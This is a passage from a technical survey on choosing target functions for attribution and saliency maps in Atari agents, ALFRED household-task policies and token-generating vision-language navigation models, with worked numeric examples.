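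Banayeeanzade and colleagues also present the activity maps as explanations of what the trained policy attends to. In one scene, the map covers an oncoming bicycle that the car has to let pass, while an ordinary policy's map is harder to interpret. Because the policy is trained to make these maps resemble human gaze, the resemblance is weak evidence about how it decides. The later layers could respond strongly to a region with little activity. The gradient of the chosen action would be a better check, because the training doesn't fit that gradient to the gaze data.

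Gaze also shows only where a person looked, not what they noticed there or how it affected their decision. It doesn't solve the problem of the car at the traffic light either, because a policy that compares two frames can work out the previous action from the objects the driver was looking at. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed to prevent this kind of copying.

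## All action scores, or the value estimate, as target: Atari agents

Most agents that play Atari games learn from reward instead of demonstrations, so they have no expert action to attribute. They have a score for each of 3 to 18 joystick actions and, in many designs, an estimate of future reward. Researchers have often attributed all the scores together, or the reward estimate, instead of the score of the action the agent took.

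### Combining the action scores

The full Jacobian contains the gradient of every action score, but it gives one map per action for every frame. In a game with 18 actions, 2,000 frames produce 36,000 maps, so researchers usually combine them.

Adding up the logits is the simplest way, but opposing effects cancel. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a ball that raises the logit for "left" by 3 and lowers the logit for "right" by 3 scores zero. Taking a norm over the actions prevents this cancellation:

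$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

With derivatives of 3 for "left" and −3 for "right", the ball now scores 4.24. It would score the same if the signs were reversed, so the map shows that the ball matters but not which action it favours.

The norm of the gradients, which takes one backward pass per action, is easy to confuse with the gradient of a norm, which takes only one. If the target is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j z_j^2$, each logit's gradient is weighted by the logit. For the household robot, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the mug, the word "pick" and the previous action score 1, 0.5 and 3.5. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the policy unchanged but changes these scores to 11, 5.5 and 18.5.

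A further option is to hide or blur an input, which changes $x$ to $x'$, and measure how far the whole list of logits moves:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(z_j(x) - z_j(x')\big)^2$$

This measure has zero slope at $x' = x$, so it requires a finite change to the input. The table compares it with the sum and the norm for the robot, including the brightness input that adds 3 to every logit. The last row subtracts the average change across the three actions before squaring.

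| Measure | Mug visible | Word "pick" | Previous action Forward | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the summed logits | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Norm of the gradients over actions | 1 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 5.20 |
| Squared change when hidden | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 13.5 |
| Squared change, average removed | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 0 |

Brightness ranks first in the first three rows, although it cannot affect the robot's choice. Squaring also exaggerates differences. The previous action scores about 4 times as much as the word under the norm, and 17 times as much under the squared change.

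### What a value target asks

Many game agents predict reward. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The state value $V(s)$ is the total it expects from state $s$ if it follows its policy, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with one branch, or stream, for the state value and another for the advantages. With $m$ actions, its last step combines them:

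$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" computed a separate map for each stream of its network, using $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ for the value and $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$ for the advantage of the best action $a^*$. In two frames from the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint when the road ahead was clear but highlighted a car directly in front of the agent.

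The state value adds the same amount to every Q-value, so the agent can choose its action from the advantages alone. The value map therefore shows what makes the situation look good or bad, not why the agent picked an action. For example, a car on the horizon may lower the expected reward whichever way the agent steers now.

In this formula the advantage terms average to zero, so the value stream's output is the mean of the Q-values. Its map is therefore the map of the summed action scores, divided by the number of actions. The sum of the Q-values has a clear meaning, unlike the sum of a policy's logits, because Q-values are predictions of reward.

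The advantage map is less reliable because the raw advantage stream, like logits, can contain a function of the image that is shared by all actions. Adding such a function to every advantage does not change any Q-value. Subtracting the average advantage before differentiating would remove the shared function.

For a greedy agent, the chosen action's Q-value is the state value, so it is a less specific target than it appears. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04. This suggests that a Q-value map may mostly describe the situation rather than the choice of action, although these figures are sizes of outputs, not of gradients.

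In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) explain actions using the chosen action's Q-value as the target. They differentiate it to make a pixel map. To make an object map, they paint over one object at a time and record the change in the Q-value. They call an object "good" if painting over it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if painting over it raises the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man, a good object is one that makes the agent expect more reward. It might raise the expected reward equally for every direction, in which case it would not explain why the agent went right. Subtracting another action's Q-value from the target would cancel the state value they share.

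### Separate maps for the policy and the value

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied actor-critic agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. These agents output both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate, which predicts future reward (the critic). In their network, a single final layer produces the action logits and the value estimate, so carelessly taking the gradient of the whole output would add the value estimate to the logits.

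They blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again and compute the squared change in the logits defined above. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives one map, and doing the same for the value estimate gives a second. According to a footnote, they used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but sharper maps aren't necessarily more accurate.

The two maps often differed. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent took aim, and the critic's map highlighted it later, shortly before the reward. In Breakout, the critic's map suddenly began to highlight the far left of the wall, where the agent was about to dig a tunnel, and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". The critic's map supports the narrower conclusion that this part of the wall had begun to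 affect the expected reward.

They also tested the maps in a case where they knew what the maps should show. They added pixels to the screen that encoded an expert's most likely action and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. The two kinds of agent could not be told apart by their play, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them. Thirty-one students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. At first, 35.5 per cent thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58.1 per cent when they saw the maps.

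This is good evidence that the squared change can find an input that strongly affects the policy. It is weaker evidence about the choice of target, because the hints determined the action almost by themselves, and using the chosen action's probability as the target would probably have found them too.

### Value gradients for debugging and training

Sometimes a developer needs to examine the value estimate itself. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, were building a dueling agent for Seaquest that scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network. When they mapped its two streams separately, the advantage stream looked normal, but the gradients of the value stream were strong and chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors that the score had not revealed, a wrongly connected layer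 and a mistake in how the streams were merged.

Rosynski and colleagues made these maps with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues had found that, for image classifiers, the method's maps partly reconstruct the input image regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that this criticism does not apply to their agents. Finding the two errors shows that the maps depend on the network to some extent, but it doesn't replace a test with randomised weights.

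In working agents, the streams differed much as they had in Enduro. For Breakout, the value map emphasised the place where the ball could break through the wall and earn many points, while the advantage map put slightly more weight on the paddle. For one Seaquest agent, the value map highlighted the oxygen bar when the submarine was running out of air. That agent had never learned to surface, so the bar affected its value estimate without leading it to surface.

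Rosynski and colleagues also looked for a link between Grad-CAM maps and the action taken, such as a highlight on the fish the agent was about to avoid, but found none. They suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging blurs the differences between objects. For the agents that predict Q-values, the choice of target may also help explain the missing link, since most of a Q-value can be the same for all actions.

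A more recent method, SRCP, uses value gradients during training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train simulated walking bodies and a robot arm from camera images, without a reward for any particular task. SRCP computes the gradient of a Q-value with respect to the image, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The image encoder then has to support predicting, from the masked image, the next image's features and the action that led to that next image.

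On four tasks with a two-legged walker, the average return was 341 when the masked images had no weight in training, 439 at the best weight, and 396 at twice that weight. The value estimate is a sensible target here because the encoder must serve many tasks rather than one action. However, the comparison varied only the weight of the masked images, so it doesn't show that value gradients choose pixels better than the gradients of another target would.

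### SARFA: specific and relevant changes

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that measures based on all actions, or on the value, highlight features irrelevant to the move being explained. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes almost every move worse, so both the value and the chosen move's Q-value change a lot. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. The squared change in the policy therefore highlights the pawn, although the value of the move Stockfish played stays the same.

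Their method, SARFA, removes or blurs one feature at a time and combines two terms. For specificity, they turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measure how much the chosen action's probability falls:

$$\Delta p = p_a(x) - p_a(x')$$

For relevance, they apply a softmax to the other actions alone and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the results after and before the change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

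$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The household robot's logits can stand in for Q-values here. Hiding the previous action lowers Forward's probability from 0.665 to 0.154 and hardly changes the relative probabilities of Pick and Stop, so $K$ is 0.98 and the score is 0.67. Hiding brightness changes no probability, so it scores zero. Hiding the mug makes Forward more likely, which gives a negative $\Delta p$. Puri and colleagues define their scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the map cannot show that an input makes the action less likely.

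The specificity term uses the chosen action's probability as its target, but measures the effect of an actual change to the input instead of a gradient. It already removes anything that affects all actions equally, such as White's queen.

The relevance term is more debatable. Suppose a driving agent scores "right" at 2 and "left" and "straight" at 0, and that without a car on the left, "left" would score 4. The car is the reason the agent doesn't go left, but removing it changes the other two actions' scores relative to each other, so the relevance term lowers the car's score from 0.80 to 0.65. Someone who asks why the agent went right instead of left would want the car to keep its full score. The term also has little effect when $\Delta p$ is small, because the harmonic mean is then close to $2\Delta p$ whatever $K$ is. This could easily happen in a game like Seaquest, where the Q-values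 of the best actions are close together.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players of moderate to good strength, who solved 15 puzzles with or without a map. The Q-value method in the table comes from another paper by Li and colleagues' group and uses the same difference in Q-values.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67 | 77.53 |
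| SARFA | 72.41 | 67.02 |
| Squared change in policy or value (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84 | 70.95 |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60 | 102.26 |

SARFA's maps helped players, while the other two kinds left them worse off than having no map. The paper's text contradicts these figures, describing the Q-value maps as slightly better than none. In a second test, strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the other two kinds.

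Both tests measure whether a map highlights the pieces that matter for the correct move. Stockfish usually finds that move, so a map that highlights those pieces comes close to explaining the program's choice. A weak agent may move for bad reasons, and a map that showed those reasons accurately would score poorly on both tests. For the Atari games, Puri and colleagues offer only example frames in which their maps look more focused.

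### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents, across 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three claims of this kind with versions of Breakout and Amidar, a maze game, that let them edit the game state. Moving the bricks, for example, produces a normal frame of a different situation, unlike blurring a patch, which creates a frame the game could never display.

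The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, because the map highlights the area around them. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not reproduce the original pattern either, so the highlight depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

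In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide it through the maze. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts across these conditions, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The score therefore influenced play, but its saliency didn't indicate how much a given change would reduce the reward.

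The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Neither the recorded games nor games in which the researchers moved the enemies showed a meaningful relationship between distance and saliency.

Atrey and colleagues ran these tests with gradient maps, blurring and object masking, and concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. The results mainly weaken the case for inferring a general strategy from a map. A map can be correct about one frame, where the tunnel is on the right, without showing how the agent responds to tunnels elsewhere.

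The paper also misreports the targets used in earlier work. It describes the maps of Wang and colleagues as gradients of the output logits, but the original targets were the state value and the best action's advantage.

### Later tests on game agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* left open whether a map could predict how an agent would respond to a change in the game. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found a case where one could, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and added up the attribution on each object in 50 frames. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, starting from the whole output vector, with each output contributing in proportion to its own value.

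In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the attribution fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, which predict Q-values, but only about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the play of DQN and QR-DQN and had almost no effect on A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring also gave heavy attribution to the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN.

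Part of the difference between the algorithms may come from the target. DQN's outputs predict reward, and the reward comes from bricks, so bricks should get high attribution scores even if they didn't influence where the paddle goes. The colour test rules this out as the full explanation, because an agent whose choices didn't depend on the bricks would have played as before.

Masking tests of game agents also require choosing an output, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out. The paper's test starts from a fully obscured frame, restores the highest-ranked parts first and tracks the agent's confidence.

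*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 in software so that gradients can pass through it. The rebuilt console's memory and screen match those of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 games tested, but the gradients are approximations because the console's logic consists of discrete steps. In principle, one could continue an agent's attribution past the pixels to the byte of memory that stores the ball's position. This would trace the attribution through the game's known mechanism, but the agent's internal mechanism would remain unknown. The paper demonstrates gradients from the joystick to the screen but doesn't test attribution maps for any agent.

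## The predicted object mask as target

In ALFRED's household tasks, an agent that chooses "pick up" must also mark the object with an interaction mask, whereas an Atari agent only has to choose a joystick action. The simulator then acts on the object whose true outline best matches the mask. The match is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two shapes share divided by the number covered by at least one of them.

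A policy can therefore predict the wrong mask and still choose the right action. Whether a gradient can help explain such an error depends on how the policy produces its mask.

### Where the mask comes from

Of the four ALFRED policies that Jain and colleagues compared, only Baseline generates its own masks. Shridhar and colleagues join its hidden state and its features for the image, the instruction and the previous action into one vector. One layer turns this vector into the action logits. A separate decoder enlarges the same vector into a 300 by 300 grid of scores, and a sigmoid turns each score $z$ into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the pixel belongs to the object. These steps are all differentiable, but the final threshold that selects the mask's pixels is not.

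*Factorizing Perception and Policy for Interactive Instruction Following* (Singh, Bhambri and colleagues, 2020) introduced MOCA, which predicts only the object's class, such as "candle". A separate pretrained detector outlines the objects in the image, and a fixed rule picks one outline of that class. The rule normally picks the outline with the highest confidence, but if the class is the same as at the previous step, it picks the one closest to the last object.

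Pashevich and colleagues use the same approach for E.T. and don't update the detector while training the agent. HiTUT, from Zhang and Chai, selects directly among the detected objects and uses the detector's mask for the selected object.

| Policy | What it predicts | Source of the mask | What one can differentiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A score for every pixel | Its own decoder | Any pixel's score |
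| MOCA | An object class | Separate detector | The class logit |
| E.T. | An object class | Separate detector | The class logit |
| HiTUT | One of the detected objects | Separate detector | The object's selection score |

In the last three policies, a small change in the scores doesn't change the mask unless it changes which class or object is selected, so the mask has no useful gradient with respect to those scores. One could differentiate the detector's mask with respect to the pixels, but this would explain how the detector outlines a mug, not why the policy selected one, because the detector never receives the instruction.

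Differentiable masks have also performed worse than masks from a detector. When Singh and colleagues replaced MOCA's detector with a decoder like Baseline's, success in seen rooms fell from 15.85 to 3.90 per cent (both without data augmentation). Nguyen, Suganuma and Okatani (2021), in *Look Wide and Interpret Twice*, made the same replacement in a policy that chooses among detected objects, and success fell from 18.9 to 3.8 per cent.

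### Reading the mask as evidence of focus

The simplest way to use a predicted mask is to inspect it. Because the mask is an output, it shows which object the agent will act on, but not which inputs led to that choice. Jain and colleagues nevertheless call predicted masks "a good indication of what the model is looking at" during an object action.

Shridhar and colleagues report that a version of Baseline without visual input still achieved some parts of its tasks, partly by memorising masks for common objects such as microwaves, which are usually in the centre of the frame. Its mask could therefore cover a microwave even though it had received no image. In policies that use a detector, the mask's outline comes from the detector, so only the choice of object is evidence about the policy.

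The pixels that determine a mask can also lie outside it. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020), Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In one street scene, their map for "sky" most strongly highlighted a tree. They suggest that the tree may help the network recognise the sky.

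Grad-CAM itself could also have produced this result. Vinogradova and colleagues warn that its highlighted area can extend beyond the part of the image that affects the chosen output, because the method uses the gradient only to weight whole feature maps. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) raises a similar objection and proposes a variant based on HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

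An experiment without gradients gives better evidence that context matters. In *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose a small region of a medical image, replaced patches around it with patches from other images, and measured the change in the region's Dice score (twice the overlap between the predicted and correct masks, divided by their combined size). Some replacements made the segmentation worse, and others improved it. The surroundings that mattered varied between networks, and even between images for the same network.

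### Reducing a mask to one number

To differentiate Baseline's mask, one has to choose an output weight $w_{uv}$ for the score $z_{uv}$ of each pixel:

$$F = \sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, z_{uv}$$

As with actions, the question we answer with attribution depends on the weights. In the last row below, $p$ is a pixel's predicted probability and $e$ is 1 if the pixel is in the expert's mask and 0 otherwise.

| Target | Output weights | What it asks |
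|---|---|---|
| Scores inside the predicted mask | 1 inside that mask, 0 elsewhere | What supports the mask the policy drew? |
| Scores inside the expert's mask | 1 on the expert's object, 0 elsewhere | What supports selecting the right object? |
| One pixel's score | 1 at that pixel, 0 elsewhere | Why is this pixel in or out? |
| All scores | 1 everywhere | What raises the scores overall? |
| Mask loss | $p - e$ at each pixel | What makes the mask differ from the expert's? |

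*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the predicted mask, the only one of the two available to a robot without a demonstration. The weights have to stay fixed during the backward pass because the thresholded mask has no useful derivative.

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) averages the scores over the whole output, on the grounds that this retains the most information. When an agent is choosing between objects, opposing effects can cancel in this average, as they do in a sum of action logits. For example, an input that moves the mask from a mug to a tomato of the same size can get an attribution of zero.

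For a fixed set of pixels, averaging instead of summing changes only the size of the gradient. Replacing scores with probabilities also changes its pattern, because it multiplies each pixel's weight by the sigmoid's slope, $p(1-p)$. Uncertain pixels then count far more than confident ones. If the uncertain pixels lie along the object's edge, the map will mostly show what affects the outline. The raw score is safer here than an action's logit, because each pixel has its own sigmoid, so its probability depends only on its own score, which is already its log-odds.

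Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, used a single point as the target in 3D scans of blood vessels. They found a compact region of high attribution near the point in 99.7 per cent of the maps for one dataset and 94.6 per cent for the other. They conclude that the network makes little use of the wider vessel structure. That result may not carry over to Baseline, whose decoder has to rebuild the whole mask from one vector. Their network, a U-Net, has direct connections from its early layers to its late ones, which make it easy to use the image right around each point.

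People have mostly judged attribution maps for segmentation by appearance. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tests them using the average probability of the correct class inside the expert's mask. The test hides the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels inside the object, then separately the highest-ranked fifth outside it, and measures how far the average falls. Hiding grid cells one at a time gave a better ranking than two gradient methods, but it was slower and its maps were less stable. The comparison favours this method because it ranks pixels by the same quantity the test measures.

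Sakib and colleagues count sensitivity to pixels outside the object as a fault, but for a household agent, detecting this sensitivity may be the most useful finding. If hiding the worktop destroys the predicted mask for a knife, the agent may have learned where knives usually lie instead of what they look like.

### "Why pick up?" and "why this object?"

Jain and colleagues give an example in which Baseline correctly chose to pick something up but predicted a mask, covering a microwave, a mug and a tomato, that overlapped little with the expert's. They computed a region map for the action label, which gave high attribution to parts of the microwave and low attribution to the tomato. They suggest using such maps to analyse failures where the action is right but the mask is wrong.

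The map explains why the agent chose to pick something up. The microwave could be good evidence for that action, for instance because agents often take heated food out of one. The map doesn't explain why the mask covered the microwave, since the gradient of the action's probability doesn't depend on the mask decoder's weights.

A small linear policy illustrates the difference. Suppose it has three inputs, all equal to 1: a visible microwave, a visible tomato and the word "tomato" in the instruction. The expert picks up the tomato. The microwave covers 800 pixels and the tomato 40, and the policy computes these scores:

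| Output | Weight: microwave visible | Weight: tomato visible | Weight: word "tomato" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Each microwave pixel | 1.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Each tomato pixel | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Both objects have positive scores, so the mask covers both. Its IoU is 0.95 with the microwave and 0.05 with the tomato, and the simulator tries to pick up the microwave. Treating all other pixels as certain background, the targets give these gradients, averaged over the pixels involved:

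| Target function | Microwave visible | Tomato visible | Word "tomato" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up" logit | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scores inside the predicted mask | 1.72 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Scores inside the expert's mask | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mask loss | 1.43 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Tomato pixels minus microwave pixels | −1.7 | 1 | 0.6 |

The "pick up" row resembles the map from Jain and colleagues, with high attribution for the microwave and little for the tomato. But if the microwave's weight for its own pixels were −1.8 instead of 1.8, the mask would cover only the tomato and this row would not change. The same action map can therefore occur with a correct mask or a badly wrong one.

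The word "tomato" gets a negative score inside the predicted mask because most of that mask covers the microwave, and the word lowers the microwave's scores. The word was shifting the mask towards the right object, but a reader could take the negative score to mean that the agent had misunderstood the instruction. The contrast between the two objects in the last row shows directly that the microwave's image region shifts the mask towards the microwave, and that the tomato's region and the word together don't quite outweigh this effect.

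Singh and colleagues describe a similar failure in a real run. Baseline was told to pick up a lettuce but picked up a cup that the instruction didn't mention, although it performed all its other actions correctly. An attribution of the chosen action would not have explained this error, because picking up was the right action and only the object was wrong.

### Objections to the mask as target

Jain and colleagues object that a mask target favours vision. Although the mask is an image, its gradient can be computed with respect to any input the decoder uses. Baseline's decoder receives language features, so one backward pass gives the gradient of a mask score with respect to each word's embedding.

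There is some evidence that language matters for choosing objects. Without it, Baseline's score for picking up objects fell from 32 to 22 per cent in seen rooms and from 21 to 9 per cent in unseen ones. These scores also depend on choosing the right actions, so they don't measure the quality of the mask alone.

MOCA separates the choice of action from the choice of object more clearly. In its standard form, the part that chooses the action receives only the step-by-step instructions, and the part that chooses the object receives only the goal statement. The gradient of an action's logit with respect to the goal's words is therefore exactly zero, and those words can receive attribution only when the target is the object class. The goal's words do have an effect, since MOCA completed 3.9 per cent of tasks in seen rooms with the goal statement alone, compared with 2.0 per cent without any language.

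The objection is stronger for some reductions than for others. The scores inside a mask partly reflect how visible the object is, whereas a contrast between two objects concerns which one the agent should act on, which the instruction often determines.

Masks matter only for object actions, which are less than a fifth of the steps. *Embodied BERT* (2021), which presents another ALFRED policy, explains that the benchmark ignores the mask during navigation and provides no correct object to learn from. Baseline's decoder still produces scores at those steps, but explaining them would be pointless. *Embodied BERT* trains its policy to predict, at each navigation step, the object the agent is heading for. This prediction provides a target at those steps, but the simulator ignores it, so the agent could predict the right object and still walk away from it.

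Many policies lack a differentiable mask, but they still choose an object, and the scores used for that choice can serve as the target. For MOCA and E.T., one can differentiate the logit for "tomato" minus the logit for "microwave", just as one would contrast two actions. For HiTUT, one can contrast the selection scores of two detected objects.

These targets can't explain every error. If MOCA correctly predicts "mug" but acts on the wrong mug, the fixed rule made that choice, so the class logit can't explain it. Replacing the rule with a random choice lowered success in seen rooms only from 25.85 to 23.66 per cent, although the paper's text describes the result as "almost half the performance". If the detector misses the tomato altogether, HiTUT produces no selection score for it that could be differentiated.

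## Actions written as tokens: vision-language navigation models

Vision-language navigation models guide a robot through a building according to a written instruction. Many recent ones are language models that also accept camera images and write each action as text. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model to write commands like "turn right 30 degrees", which a separate controller carries out on a legged robot. *NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives "The next action is move forward 75 cm." as an example of its model's output. In both systems, a short program searches the text for the type of action (forward, turn left, turn right or stop) and the amount.

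The models generate this text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step they compute a logit for every token in their vocabulary, so "move forward 75 cm" has no single logit of its own. One can differentiate the logit or probability of one token, or the probability of the whole sequence $y_1, \dots, y_n$, whose logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

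Two studies that include NaVILA use different target functions. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the selected action's logit. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the average log-probability of the generated tokens.

### Where the decision falls in the sentence

In NaVid's example, the word "move" determines whether the agent moves, turns or stops. Once the model has written "move", the word "forward" is nearly certain, so its log-probability has almost no gradient, even though a researcher might well pick "forward" as the target. A right turn involves two choices, at "turn" and at "right".

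Suppose the model gives "move" a probability of 0.9, "75" a probability of 0.5, and the other seven tokens (counting the full stop) 0.999 each. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as confidence grows, so each token contributes in proportion to $1 - p$ if the inputs otherwise affect all tokens equally. Integrated gradients attributions instead add up to the change from the baseline. For that row, suppose blurring the images lowers "move" to 0.6 and "75" to 0.4 and changes nothing else.

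| Target and method | Other seven tokens (%) | "move" (%) | "75" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit, plain gradient | 78 | 11 | 11 |
| Average log-probability, plain gradient | 1 | 16 | 82 |
| Average log-probability, integrated gradients | 0 | 65 | 35 |

If the target uses logits, the attribution map mostly explains the sentence format. If it averages log-probabilities instead, the near-certain words only shrink all the scores by adding to the token count. The plain gradient then mainly explains why the model wrote 75 cm rather than 50 cm, but the reader probably wants to know why it moved forward at all.

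Integrated gradients does better here, but only because the baseline leaves the format unchanged. If the baseline also corrupted the part of the prompt that asks for an action, the probability of the opening "The" might rise from 0.01 to 0.999. "The" would then contribute 4.6 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.41 for "move".

The type of action and its distance are easy to explain separately. The probability of "The next action is move forward" includes every distance that could follow, so a target that stops there explains the type of action. The log-probability of "75", given those words, explains the distance. To find out why the robot moved instead of turning, one can subtract the logit of "turn" from the logit of "move" at the point where the two sentences diverge, since the contributions of the identical opening words cancel.

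### Filler words, object words and "move forward"

In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filler words in models that describe pictures. They made a map for each generated word from the gradients of its logit with respect to the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. They then combined the maps, giving more weight to words that respond more to the image than to the text, and none to words that respond more to the text.

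The test used sentences built so that the filler words were known, such as "I see a dog as well as a chair". Weighting the words raised the share of attribution inside the correct image regions from 45 per cent, without any filtering, to 92.5 per cent. The ratio of attribution on content words to that on filler words rose from 9.16 to 89.29, but a large rise is unsurprising because the weighting is designed to suppress filler.

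The same weighting could fail in navigation. If a robot moves forward mainly because the instruction tells it to, the word "move" depends more on the text than on the image, so the weighting would discard the only word that states the decision.

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) score each image patch without gradients, by how well its features match the output weights of the generated word. They then subtract what earlier words account for. Otherwise, the map for "fork" would also highlight the plate mentioned just before it. Makowski and colleagues applied this method to navigation models and found that it located screens, stairs and doors well, but its maps for "move forward" were diffuse. They point out that "move forward" doesn't correspond to any single thing in the scene.

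Finding the image patches that match the word "stairs" comes close to explaining why the model produced it. But the model might choose "forward" because of an open floor, a doorway further on and an unfinished instruction, none of which has to resemble the word. A diffuse map for "forward" is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the scene.

### The selected action's logit

Yao and colleagues also work with attention weights. Let $A_{l,h,t}(i,j)$ be the attention from instruction word $i$ to patch $j$ of frame $t$, in layer $l$ and attention head $h$ (one of several parallel attention units in a layer). With $F$ as the selected action's logit, the score for each pair of word and patch is

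$$M_t(i,j) = \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{l,h} \left[ A_{l,h,t}(i,j)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{l,h,t}(i,j)} \right]_+$$

This is gradient times input, with attention weights in place of the inputs. The factor $\alpha_{l,h}$ gives more weight to heads with large gradients, and the sum covers layers 8 to 15. Yao and colleagues define $F$ as the logit of the selected action but don't specify a token, so $F$ could be the logit of "move" or of the nearly redundant "forward".

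The formula covers only attention from instruction words to the image. The model may also use the image directly while generating the action, for example to avoid an obstacle the instruction doesn't mention, and the attribution map would miss that influence. DEX-AR instead uses the attention of the token being generated.

The bracket with the plus sign sets negative values to zero, which matters when the maps are used to diagnose errors. In one failure, the instruction told the robot to pass a stove on its way into the dining room, but the robot turned towards the stove. The word "stove" scored high and "passing by" scored low, which Yao and colleagues interpret as neglect of the action phrase. But "passing by" may have lowered the logit for turning, as it should, and been outweighed, in which case the formula would have set its negative contribution to zero. Subtracting the logit for going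 straight on from the logit for turning, and keeping the signs, would show whether the phrase was neglected or outweighed.

### Weighting the history by instruction stage

The model also receives earlier frames, some of which show landmarks the robot has already passed. To decide which of them bear on the current action, Yao and colleagues compute $p_t(i)$, the share of frame $t$'s attribution that falls on word $i$, and the average position of that attribution in an instruction of $L$ words:

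$$\mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1}{L-1}\, p_t(i)$$

A value of 0 is the first word and 1 the last, much like the measure Jain and colleagues used for ALFRED. Each earlier frame then gets a weight $\gamma_t$ according to how close its position is to that of the current frame $T$:

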